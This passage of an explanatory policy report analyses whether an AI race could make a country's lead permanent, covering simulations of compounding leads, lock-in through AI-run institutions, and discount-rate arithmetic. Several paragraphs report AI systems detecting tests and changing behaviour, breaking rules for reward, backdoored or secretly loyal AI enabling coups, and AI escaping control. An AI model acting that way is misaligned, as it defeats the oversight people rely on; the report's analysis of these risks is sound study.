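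Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still change the outcome once the leader was five times richer. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and other supplies, which slows the leader's research and its use of AI. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower persuades other countries not to adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years, among runs that would otherwise have reached one.

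| Policy once the leader is five times richer | With self-accelerating AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent a 100-fold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years in self-accelerating runs and 6.9 years in the others. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial worked about 25 percent of the time in self-accelerating runs if the follower started early. In the other runs, it worked nearly as well after some delay as it did when started early.

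### How much the percentages mean

The share of runs that end in a 100-fold gap depends on the range chosen for a, so it is not the probability that such a gap will occur. Sytsma drew values of a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so by assumption about 62 percent of the runs should have had a positive a, which means self-accelerating AI progress. A positive a always widens the gap in this model, because a × d is then negative and b × c never is.

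The chance of a 100-fold gap depends heavily on the assumed chance of self-accelerating progress. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would be expected to have self-accelerating progress, and 1,942 of these, or nearly four in five, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs expected to lack it, only 82, or about one in 18, did so. Someone who puts the chance of self-accelerating progress at 10 percent should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13 percent of the time, and someone who puts it at 90 percent should expect one about 70 percent of the time. The simulations provide much more information about the effects of self-accelerating progress than about how likely it is.

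The strength of the acceleration is uncertain too. To get the upper limit of 0.50, Sytsma started from an estimate that automating AI research would speed up software progress about fourfold. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after followers have copied what they can. If only a twentieth remained, the limit would be about 0.1. People who argue over whether leads last are disagreeing about how large this remaining fraction is.

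The model also keeps every value constant for 20 years, so a follower 50 times poorer than the leader copies no more urgently than one 10 percent poorer. Sytsma points out that if copying intensified as the gap grew, some gaps that widen forever in the model would stop growing at a very large size. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that AI always does what its owners want.

The results for denial depend on how strong Sytsma assumed the policy would be. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, so it can stop the self-acceleration only in runs where a was below 0.06. A policy that slowed the leader's research more would have worked more often. On the other hand, denial resembles the export controls that the United States now imposes on China, but the United States is the leader, and a follower five times poorer than the leader might have little to withhold. The figures for runs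 without self-acceleration come from only about 80 runs.

None of this refutes Sytsma's main result that a lead can compound for more than one reason, and that the reason affects what a follower can do about it. But it means a government should not treat the 51 percent as a forecast, or the 92.8 percent as a guarantee that it can act late.

### Would a lead of a few months be enough?

The American lead over China has averaged about seven months, which might be too short to become decisive even if advanced AI makes leads compound. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2019 that a lead that short could be decisive even if AI progress were gradual. He thought a country 30 years ahead of all the others during the industrial era could probably have conquered them. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than it was in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of four months to three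 years might have the same effect, and leads of that length are common in technology.

His example was the Germany of 1939 sent back in time to fight the world of 1910. One reader objected that its tanks would soon have run out of fuel, because the world of 1910 could not have supplied enough. A country's technology depends on suppliers, as Davidson also found when he considered self-sufficiency.

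Kokotajlo later described a different mistake in his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("soft takeoff" means gradual but fast AI progress, and DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company keeps 30 ideas secret in a field that produces 10 a year, its rivals need three years to catch up. If everyone produces ideas 10 times faster, the same 30 ideas give it a lead of less than four months.

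Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars speeding up on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. The same happens to the two countries in Davidson's equation. But most of a project's progress usually comes from ideas that everyone can use, which Kokotajlo compared to a strong wind pushing both cars. If the wind provides 90 percent of the acceleration, the distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot. Keeping a three-year lead during rapid progress would then be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century.

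He still thought that a single company doing 30 percent of the important research at the start of such a period could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also expected secrets to leak more slowly than AI improves, because spying and hiring still depend on people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had criticized the original argument, accepted that a major power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

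In an online exchange in 2025, Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how easily followers could copy a leader's products. Kokotajlo argued that if one country's AI made progress 100 times faster than usual, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take its products apart and understand them, by which time the products would be obsolete. A six-month lead at that speed would be like 50 years of ordinary progress. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, because a copier starts with more clues. They then realized that Davidson was imagining a follower with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo was not.

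Davidson also calculated how fast a company would have to grow for a lead of months to let it overtake the rest of the world. He imagined a company with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of factories and robots, and nine months before a rival caught up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion, to overtake it in time. Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double just after AGI, and bet against a company growing fast enough. He later thought it somewhat more plausible, because the company's AI might have improved a great deal by the time the nine months began.

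Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether reaching any particular level of AI first would give a decisive advantage. If AI progresses through a long series of levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. The advantage would depend on the size of the lead, and they give several reasons why the lead might stay small. AI companies' security can probably stop ordinary criminals, but not a determined government, which could steal a finished model. A government that expected to fall under a rival's control might also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers.

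An intelligence explosion could create a large gap quickly, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would also make the AI harder for anyone to control. If the leader lost control of its AI, no country would have a decisive strategic advantage. This objection matters to countries deciding whether to race, but it would not reassure the follower, which might be no better off under an uncontrolled AI than under a foreign government.

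Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how the likelihood of a decisive advantage affects the decision to race. If both countries hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 1, and a country that holds back while the other races scores 0. Supporters of racing would give 4 to a country that races alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 3, because they consider a decisive advantage less likely than supporters do, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

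Even with this change, racing is never worse than holding back on these numbers, and it is better if the rival races. If racing alone scored 3.1, racing would again be better whatever the rival did. Their argument therefore also depends on their later claim that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, and that deterrence and agreements can make racing less attractive. They add that if AI does not provide a decisive advantage, losing is much less frightening, because the losers may catch up in time.

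### Waiting for proof that a lead is compounding

In the canyon, the planner could wait for research and still choose freely afterwards. A follower in an AI race might wait to see whether the leader's advantage grows or fades. Sytsma warns that waiting for certainty is a choice, and that the harm from waiting grows at an increasing rate as the gap widens. By the time the evidence is clear, the follower may no longer be able to do much about the leader's advantage.

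The figures for strong denial show how much this depends on the cause of the lead. Suppose the leader has an even chance of becoming 100 times richer, which the follower scores as a loss of 100, and that the lead will otherwise fade. Strong denial lowers the follower's score by 10. The follower can act now, or wait until the leader is five times richer, when it will know that the lead is compounding.

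If the lead comes from self-accelerating AI, doing nothing has an average cost of 50. Acting now prevents the loss in 25 percent of the bad cases, so the average total cost is 10 + 37.5 = 47.5. Waiting for the news and then acting prevents it in only 11.5 percent of them, and the average cost is 49.25. A follower who waits therefore saves only 0.75 compared with doing nothing, and would have done slightly better by acting without the news.

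If the lead comes from spending on hardware, denial works in 92.8 percent of the bad cases even when the leader is already five times richer. Acting now costs about 13.6 on average, assuming it works equally well, while waiting and acting only if necessary costs 8.6. The information gained by waiting is worth 5, so the follower should wait. Waiting is therefore the right choice in one case and the wrong one in the other, and the follower may not know which case it is in.

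The example treats early action as safe, and Sytsma's model also leaves out any downside to the follower of intervening. If the follower acted early by rushing out its own AI, and this added a danger worth 5 points, acting now would lead to a loss of 52.5 points in the self-accelerating case, which is worse than doing nothing. The fear that a lead may compound therefore justifies early action only if the action does not create an equally serious danger. Preparing export controls or building spare chip factories might meet that condition, but skipping safety tests probably would not.

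A follower could also look for earlier signs. Sytsma recommends monitoring how fast the leader is spreading AI through its economy, how much income it is putting into hardware, and how much its models improve through use. The effects of these would appear in the income gap only later. The share of AI research that AI does without human help would also be useful to track, because it bears on whether AI progress is starting to speed itself up.

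Kokotajlo now argues for delaying superintelligence. According to Lawfare, "AI 2040", a policy roadmap he co-wrote, has the United States and China being extremely open with each other about their AI research so that neither feels forced to race. This could help both countries notice a dangerous lead while they could still respond. But like the inspections Tan discusses, such openness could also cause a rush if it showed that one side was nearly ready.

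Even a 100-fold gap need not be permanent. The preface to the RAND report describes falling behind as "essentially permanent", but the simulations stop after 20 years, and Sytsma writes in the conclusion that a decisive economic advantage can end. Davidson expects that even a country with 90 percent of the world's output would eventually run out of new technology to discover, and that other countries would then catch up.

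The leader could prevent this by using its temporary lead to take something that others could not get back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson suggests that a country far ahead in technology could claim most of the rest, and would still have it after other countries had learned everything it knew. The leader would have to hold what it had taken for as long as the advantage was supposed to last, and no human government has kept power for more than a small part of history.

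## AI-run institutions that could hold power for very long periods

Many rulers have wanted to keep their society unchanged forever. They failed because they died, their supporters deserted them or somebody stronger invaded. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AGI could remove these causes of failure, so that an institution run by AI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say little about whether anyone would do it. They assume that the institution already dominates the world, for example because most of the major powers agreed to set it up.

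They call a feature of the world locked in from a given moment if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before that moment and is much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. Another is "global value lock-in", after which everyone with power holds values from a much smaller range than before and is very unlikely to adopt others. By this definition, a feature can be locked in even if somebody could still change it. For example, a dictatorship is locked in if the dictator could give up power tomorrow but almost certainly never will.

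### How an institution could last for a million years

An institution can pursue its founders' values for a million years only if it keeps an accurate record of those values. Writing preserves words, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead. The founders might leave digital copies of their own brains, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with them.

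Computers can preserve such a mind almost perfectly by comparing copies. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of containing a particular error, going with the majority of three copies cuts the chance of that error to about 1 in 3,400, and using five copies cuts it to about 1 in 100,000. This works only if the copies fail independently, so the institution would keep them in different parts of the world and replace any that an earthquake or a fire destroyed.

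The institution also needs AI that will pursue the recorded values. Nobody knows how to guarantee this, but Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would find it easier than AI companies do today. AI of roughly human ability would be enough to run the institution. Without competitors, it could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying a system's thinking in great detail before using it. It could also accept AI whose values were only close to the founders', since the values of human successors would probably differ more.

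Even a well-designed AI might come to want something different as it learned about a changing world. To guard against this, the institution could often reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state and consult a fresh copy of the original mind on difficult decisions. The philosopher William MacAskill, summarizing the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

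Madison's ghost would need to learn a lot before ruling on a case about drones, and whoever briefed him could influence the ruling. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore brief many copies in different ways and let them discuss the case. A majority vote would remove random changes of mind, as it removes random errors in storage, but it would not help if an argument persuaded every copy in the same way. To catch that, copies that had not heard the argument could examine those that had. If the two groups still disagreed, the institution could choose a safe compromise and avoid the argument in future. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress so that new dilemmas rarely came up.

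An institution that accepts stagnation could therefore stay the same most easily. This is why Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that such an institution could last for millions of years on Earth. To last for billions of years, it would have to leave the planet before the sun made it uninhabitable, which would require some new technology.

Natural disasters are a smaller obstacle. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying civilization this century. At that rate, a civilization would last about a million years on average. AI should survive such disasters better than humans, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by blocking sunlight for a few years. People would starve, but AI could run on nuclear power.

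The remaining task is to stop anyone from overthrowing the institution. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so using one AI to watch each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade, and after two decades at the slower rate, the cost would be about $2,400. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space.

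They consider the arguments about storage, disasters and rivals solid, but are less certain about those on alignment and drift. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if nobody meets aliens.

### What ended past regimes

If death, revolt, foreign rivals, new technology and changing ideas each have a 1 percent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime will last about 20 years on average. Removing one of these causes extends this to about 25 years, and removing four extends it to about 100. A regime can last for many thousands of years only if its rulers almost eliminate all five.

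AI could eliminate death and succession most completely. An AI system does not age, and with enough copies it can survive an accident or an assassination. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. How much this would matter is less clear. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But they also cite a preliminary analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if people did not age, presumably because something else would soon have removed most of them.

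Some revolts succeed because soldiers and police join them or refuse to stop them. AI would prevent these revolts if it did the work of the soldiers and police and reliably obeyed the government. Other revolts succeed because the rebels are too strong even for loyal troops, and AI would prevent these if the government's machines were powerful enough. But if AI controlled all the armed forces, someone who gained control of the AI could take over the whole state at once.

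Foreign rivals are harder to eliminate. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. Rivals can also undermine a regime without invading. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in other countries were obviously richer and happier. Japan had almost given up guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI alone would not remove this threat, because a rival could have AI too. Removing it would require one power to dominate the world, or defense to become so easy that nobody could conquer anyone else.

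AI would initially make new technology a greater threat to regimes by speeding up invention. The printing press helped Protestantism spread, and a regime might face many such upheavals within a few years. The threat would shrink once there was little left to invent, or if a dominant power banned any invention that might weaken it.

Ideas change partly because each generation grows up with different views from the last. AI could make ordinary people's views matter less, since a government whose machines produce the food and command the army would not need its people's cooperation. AI could also make those views easier to control. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems, and their makers could choose their goals. A dictator who chose his subjects' goals might not need secret police, because they would sincerely support him. People may also learn to edit their own minds, and a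 religious zealot might choose to make himself unable to doubt his faith.

### How much this century might settle

MacAskill thinks that events this century will reduce the variance of the future's value by about a third, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If the long-run future is now equally likely to go well or badly, and by 2100 one of these has become 79 percent likely, about a third of the variance will be gone. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but that is a lot for one century to settle. The figure is MacAskill's own judgment, not the result of a model, and he assumes that AI is reasonably likely to cause explosive technological progress.

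One reason for his estimate is that a government can secure permanent power in stages. It might first make itself very likely to survive for 10 years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the risk of losing power is 10 percent in the first period and halves in each later period, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never losing power. With a constant 10 percent risk per decade, it would have only a 35 percent chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years.

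In this example, more than three-quarters of the total risk comes in the first 30 years. The loser's best chance of recovery would therefore come early.

Rulers might start building very stable AI-run institutions without wanting to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if AI speeds up wars and shifts of power, leaders may need far more stable institutions just to stay in power for their own lifetimes. Once they had those institutions, they could extend their power further with little extra effort.

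MacAskill also describes how the distribution of power could become permanent without a single winner. If defending a star system proves far easier than attacking it, whoever claims star systems first could keep them indefinitely, and countries that were strong when space settlement began would have the most. A country that came second in AI might keep its independence and a small share of the star systems, with no way to increase that share. MacAskill admits that past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary, but he thinks more advanced technology might make such advantages last.

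### Competition, decay and aliens

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that values could be locked in this way. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's 2022 book, he argues that immortality is not enough to produce either a takeover or stable values. Until recently people thought bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, but their values often change. Hanson thinks only a very sudden leap in AI ability could let one power impose its will everywhere, and he doubts this will happen.

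Finnveden and colleagues assume dominance and describe ways to prevent drift, so they do not rely on immortality alone. Hanson's first point is therefore an objection to their assumption of dominance. Whether a country could gain such dominance depends on how AI leads grow, as in Sytsma's and Davidson's models.

Hanson's second point, in Overcoming Bias' *Will World Government Rot?*, is that a world government might decay because it would have no competitors to keep it efficient. He notes similar problems in old firms, which grow more slowly, in legal systems, which become more tangled, and in industries with only a few firms, which innovate less. Large software systems also become harder to change as people adapt them to new uses, and companies almost always replace them eventually.

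*The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found some support for this. It applied methods for studying the risk of death in aging humans to the lifespans of hundreds of premodern states, and found that the risk of a state ending rose over roughly its first two centuries and then leveled off. Tim Kohler, an archaeologist on the study, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* that droughts and other disasters are often just triggers whose effect depends on conditions inside the society. An institution that could survive any asteroid might therefore still fail because of its internal conditions.

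All of those states had human officials, and most had neighbors who could exploit their weakness. Resetting AI to an earlier state might prevent some kinds of decay, especially if the institution had also stopped changing its technology, because unmodified software on unchanged hardware does not become more tangled. An institution that wanted to keep growing would have more trouble avoiding decay. But a stagnant institution could survive only if nobody outside it kept progressing, so its stability would depend on continued dominance.

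In another post, Hanson worries that a world government could preserve itself more easily, even if it were harmful, because it would have no outside threats, and that it might promise more than it could deliver. In his Overcoming Bias post *Beware Competent World Govt*, he says that a world government of any existing kind probably would not last long, but that a more competent one might be good at preventing rivals from emerging. He expects that competence to come from futarchy, his proposal to choose policies by betting on which will best achieve agreed goals. AI that governed well might provide the same competence.

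Hanson's last objection is that aliens would compete with any power on Earth within about a billion years, so its rule would not last forever. Finnveden and colleagues also expect aliens to end some forms of lock-in eventually. But that limit is too distant to matter much to a government deciding whether to race for AI.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case that this may be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he agrees that technology could remove most causes of change, but thinks competition between societies would be the hardest to remove. Even a government with perfect control at home might face an attack from abroad. Karnofsky gives three reasons why such competition might stop mattering. The first country with advanced AI might quickly become too strong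 to challenge, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or space settlements might be easy to defend.

If competition continued, the result might still be predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious, hardworking and aggressive digital beings might end up populating most of the galaxy. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this kind of outcome, which almost nobody would have chosen, an "evolutionary future". Assadi thinks a world government, strong cooperation between many countries, or a strong advantage for defenders could each in principle prevent it. These are nearly the same three conditions that Karnofsky thinks could end military competition and make lock-in possible. Preventing either an evolutionary future or lock-in may therefore make the other more likely.

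Under the present "anarchy" among states, a state can fall behind and recover partly because its rivals also have each other to worry about. Rendall and colleagues think a state with superintelligence might impose a hierarchy instead. That would remove this protection. They add that if the AI escaped human control, it might end up at the top. Both the winner and the defeated country would then be subordinate to it.

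### Would the winning state hold together?

The plan to reset, test and supervise AI works only if testing reveals what the AI would really do. Rendall and colleagues report that advanced AI systems can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes change their behavior as a result. They also cite investigations of incidents in the summer of 2026 as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward. Finnveden and colleagues answer this kind of worry by arguing that the testers would be as capable as the AI they were testing and could examine its internal workings. The testers would have no such advantage while AI was improving rapidly, which is when a country would be trying to turn its lead into permanent power.

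Finnveden and colleagues think that if alignment fails, misaligned AI will probably end up ruling the world, rather than ordinary politics returning. So doubting that AI could ever be made obedient is a reason to think no government's rule would be permanent, but not a reason to think the losers of an AI race would recover.

A state that won an AI race might lose its own form of government. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overrides every other political and military authority. An engineer or a hacker might insert a backdoor, or an AI might be secretly loyal to one person. Amadori and colleagues think democracies would be especially vulnerable. Rendall and colleagues raise the same concern about an American monopoly, which could strengthen dictators at home. Americans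 who want to beat China to preserve democracy therefore have to consider the risk that winning could end democracy in their own country.

A coup in the winning state would not necessarily help the losing one. The new rulers would control the same machines and might be crueler than the old. The losing state would be more likely to benefit if the coup failed halfway and the winning state split into two sides that each needed allies. A single AI system that obeyed one person would make such a split less likely but a coup easier.

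The winner might also choose not to lock anything in. Finnveden and colleagues think few people might want to build an institution whose goals they could never change. They suggest that an institution could protect basic rights permanently and leave everything else open to democratic votes or moral debate. MacAskill points out that even a world dictator might later give up power. He thinks this is unlikely, because a dictator would never have to listen to opposing arguments, and because people who seize power are more likely to be narcissists, sadists or psychopaths.

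Staying open to change is also difficult. Karnofsky observes that a society that avoids lock-in gives its successors another chance to choose it, while one that chooses lock-in may make it permanent within a few years. If the government in power had a 1 percent chance of choosing lock-in each year, the chance of this happening within a century would be 63 percent. MacAskill therefore thinks it might be necessary to lock in some institutions to prevent worse kinds of lock-in. Hanson objects that any authority strong enough to do that could impose its own values permanently.

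### Keeping one side down

Finnveden and colleagues ask what it would take to preserve one particular set of values. A government that fears losing an AI race would instead ask whether its defeat would last, since a winner whose values changed completely could still keep the loser from regaining power.

| What it would take | To preserve the winner's regime and values | To keep the loser down |
|---|---|---|
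| Power over the loser | No, if the winner can defend itself | Yes, unless something else limits the loser's share |
| AI that reliably obeys | Yes | Only if AI does the enforcing |
| Values that do not drift | Yes | No, because later rulers may also want control |
| No successful coups | Yes | No, unless a coup splits the winner or brings in rulers who would free the loser |
| Young people who accept the regime | Yes, if the regime depends on their support | No, if the loser's people are too weak to resist |

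Foreign rule can outlast the institution that established it. The British Crown took over from the East India Company in 1858, but India remained under British rule for almost another 90 years. Conversely, MacAskill thinks a country could use AI to lock in its own constitution without ruling anyone else, provided it could keep foreigners out. Two rivals could each do this and stay independent.

A defeat needs fewer steps to become permanent, but the winner must project power abroad and keep wanting to. Losers have often recovered because the victors lost interest. Germany rebuilt its armed forces in the 1930s after Britain and France failed to enforce the limits they had imposed in 1919. AI could make such neglect less likely by replacing human inspectors, who tire of the work and want to go home.

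AI could also bind the winner. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could enforce agreements indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret them. Two countries making such a treaty would each need to verify that all military and police AI in both countries would obey it. A winner could impose a treaty of this kind as a condition of peace, and the loser might then remain disarmed even after the winner's voters wanted to release it. AI enforcement could also help the weaker side if it agreed to a deal before losing, because the stronger side could not later break its promise to share power.

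Some defeats would last without continued enforcement. Rome did not have to guard the people of Carthage after killing or enslaving them. A country that claimed most of the resources in space might only need to defend them. A winner could also change how the loser's children are educated, or eventually alter their minds, until they no longer wanted independence. People who care only about their descendants' happiness might not regard this as a loss, while people who care about their nation might consider it the worst outcome.

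A government that fears defeat therefore has to judge what the winner would want as well as what the winner's AI could do. The United States could have kept Japan poor after 1945, but chose to help it recover. A winner with similar aims might leave the loser a good chance of recovery in any given year, while a hostile winner with reliable AI might reduce that chance almost to zero. How much worse the second outcome would be depends partly on how much the government values the distant future.

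## How much more a permanent loss weighs than a recoverable one

A defeat costs a country something every year until it recovers. Let D be the yearly loss, r the discount rate, and h the recovery rate, which is the chance that the losing side regains a comparable position in any given year. The loss in year t counts only if the country is still behind, which has a probability of e^(−ht), and discounting multiplies it by a further e^(−rt). Adding up all the years gives:

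recoverable loss = D / (r + h)

permanent loss = D / r

The permanent loss is 1 + h/r, or (r + h)/r, times as large as the recoverable one. In the table, D is 1 and h is 2 percent, so recovery takes 50 years on average, which is longer than Japan's took and shorter than China's. These values, like those in the later examples, are illustrative, not estimates.

| Discount rate | Recoverable loss | Permanent loss | Ratio |
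|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 47.6 | 1,000 | 21 |
| 1% | 33.3 | 100 | 3 |
| 2% | 25 | 50 | 2 |
| 6% | 12.5 | 16.7 | 1.3 |

Cutting the discount rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent makes the permanent loss 20 times larger but less than doubles the recoverable one, because the country will probably have recovered before the distant years. Two governments using these two rates could therefore agree about how bad defeat would be each year, and nearly agree about a recoverable defeat, but disagree by a factor of 20 about a permanent one.

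In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses similar mathematics to ask whether people today can improve the far future. He supposes that later events may wipe out any difference someone makes, with the same probability every year, and shows that this acts like a discount rate. He points out that a difference can disappear in two ways: the better state may end, or it may have come about anyway. In an AI race, the benefit of winning ends if the loser recovers or if the winner later suffers the same defeat. Suppose a loser could never recover, but a winner had a 2 percent chance each year of falling into the same position. At a discount rate of 1 percent, winning would be worth only a third as much as if the winner were safe forever.

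Assuming a constant recovery rate may also be too optimistic. If the winner were moving towards lock-in, the loser might have a 2 percent chance of recovery each year for 30 years and none afterwards. It would have a 55 percent chance of never recovering. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the loss would be about 60, compared with 33 if the 2 percent chance continued indefinitely and 100 if the defeat were permanent from the start.

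### The dispute over the discount rate

Economists have argued about the discount rate mostly in connection with climate change, where the costs come early and the benefits late. *An Intergenerational Issue* (2022) contrasts Nicholas Stern, who recommended 1.4 percent in 2007, with William Nordhaus, who suggested 6 percent in 1994. It also lists scholars who preferred zero, including the philosopher Derek Parfit. With a recovery rate of 2 percent, a permanent loss is 2.4 times as bad as a recoverable one at Stern's rate, 1.3 times as bad at Nordhaus's, and infinitely worse at zero.

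Many governments start from a formula called the Ramsey Rule:

r = δ + μg

Pure time preference, δ, is the discount applied to later wellbeing simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and μ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent, solely to allow for the possibility that humanity dies out, according to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016). The other 1.3 percentage points of his discount rate came from expected growth, and critics thought the total was too low.

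Surveyed experts disagree less about the discount rate than the famous names in the debate do. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) found that more than three-quarters of them would accept a rate of 2 percent. In a working paper, Drupp and colleagues reported that the answers of the 200 or so experts ranged from 0 to 10 percent, with a mean of 2.27 percent. *Meta-emulation* (2025) compared such recommendations with studies that estimate the damage from an extra ton of carbon. Those studies assumed more impatience than the experts advised, which lowered the median estimate by $21 a ton.

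Official discount rates differ too. The British government uses 3.5 percent, made up of 0.5 for pure time preference, 2 for growth and 1 for the risk of catastrophe. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommended 3 percent for the first 30 years, falling in steps to 2.25 percent for years 76 to 125. The US government lowered its default rate from 3 percent to 2 in 2023, but in February 2025 it withdrew the new guidance and restored the 2003 version, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* describes. Freeman and Groom observe in their technical annexes that governments often reach different answers even after thorough study.

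The right discount rate for an AI defeat depends on what D measures. If defeat cost a country the same number of dollars every year, a rate of 2 or 3 percent would be reasonable, because richer people would miss those dollars less. But defeat might cost the country a fixed fraction of a growing income, so that the loss grew as fast as the economy. If μ is 1, this growth exactly offsets the g in the Ramsey Rule, leaving only pure time preference and any allowance for catastrophe. Growth is also no reason to discount the loss of independence if people value independence as much when they are rich as when they are poor. For losses like these, the rate is 1.5 percent with the British figures and 0.1 percent with Stern's. Most of the remaining examples use 1 percent.

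A low discount rate also puts most of the weight on years that nobody can forecast. At 0.1 percent, 88 percent of a permanent loss falls more than 125 years from now, compared with 8 percent at a rate of 2 percent. For that period, Freeman and Groom want the government to analyze the effects on welfare directly, and they do not recommend any fixed rate.

### A small chance of permanence

A government will rarely know whether a defeat would be permanent. Suppose it puts the chance at 5 percent and otherwise expects a recovery rate of 2 percent. At a discount rate of 0.1 percent, with D still equal to 1, the permanent case adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to the expected loss, and the recoverable case adds 0.95 × 47.6, or about 45. The 5 percent chance therefore accounts for more than half of the total. At a discount rate of 2 percent, it accounts for only 2.5 out of about 26.

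The permanent case contributes more than half of the expected loss when its probability is above 1/(2 + h/r), where h is the recovery rate and r is the discount rate. With a recovery rate of 2 percent, that threshold is 33 percent at a discount rate of 2 percent, 25 percent at 1 percent, and 4.5 percent at 0.1 percent.

As with Japan and Carthage, averaging the recovery rates hides this. A 5 percent chance of no recovery and a 95 percent chance of a 2 percent recovery rate average to 1.9 percent a year. Using that average in the formula gives a loss of 50 at the lowest discount rate, but the correct figure is about 95.

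This gives a patient government reason to worry about permanent defeat even if it considers it unlikely. It also makes the government's decision depend on a probability it can't measure well, since raising the estimate from 5 percent to 10 percent would add nearly 50 to the loss. Tarsney similarly concludes that allowing for uncertainty strengthens the case for trying to influence the far future, but that the case may then rest on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, which philosophers call fanaticism.

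### The break-even chance of winning

Whether to race depends on the chance of gain as well as the size of the loss. Suppose two countries could agree to split 100 units of power equally. If they race instead, the winner gets 90 and the loser 10. The break-even chance is the probability of winning above which racing is better than the guaranteed 50.

A country that values every unit equally gains 40 by winning and loses 40 by losing, so its break-even chance is 50 percent. With logarithmic utility, a common form of concave utility, each doubling is worth the same amount. Winning multiplies the country's share by 1.8, which is worth ln 1.8 = 0.59. Losing divides it by 5, which costs ln 5 = 1.61. If p is the probability of winning, the country breaks even when:

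0.59p = 1.61(1 − p)

This gives p = 73 percent.

Logarithmic utility corresponds to μ = 1. Freeman and Groom think μ is most likely between 1 and 1.5 for Britain and recommend 1.25. Using 1.25 would raise the break-even chance to 78 percent. But their evidence is about people's consumption, and a government may value power differently.

These calculations are for a single year. If victory and defeat both last forever, dividing both sides of the equation by r leaves the break-even chance at 73 percent. If both fade at 2 percent a year, with each country returning to 50, the divisor is r + h and the break-even chance is still 73 percent. Permanence therefore raises the stakes but changes the break-even chance only if one outcome lasts longer than the other.

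Suppose defeat is permanent but victory fades, because rivals copy the winner's technology and then share power with the winner. At a discount rate of 1 percent, the gain from winning is 0.59/0.03 = 19.6 and the loss from defeat is 1.61/0.01 = 160.9. The break-even chance of winning is 160.9/(160.9 + 19.6), or 89 percent. If victory is permanent and the loser can recover, the gain is 58.8 and the loss is 53.6, so the break-even chance falls to 48 percent.

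| Defeat | Victory | Break-even chance, logarithmic utility | Break-even chance, linear utility |
|---|---|---|---|
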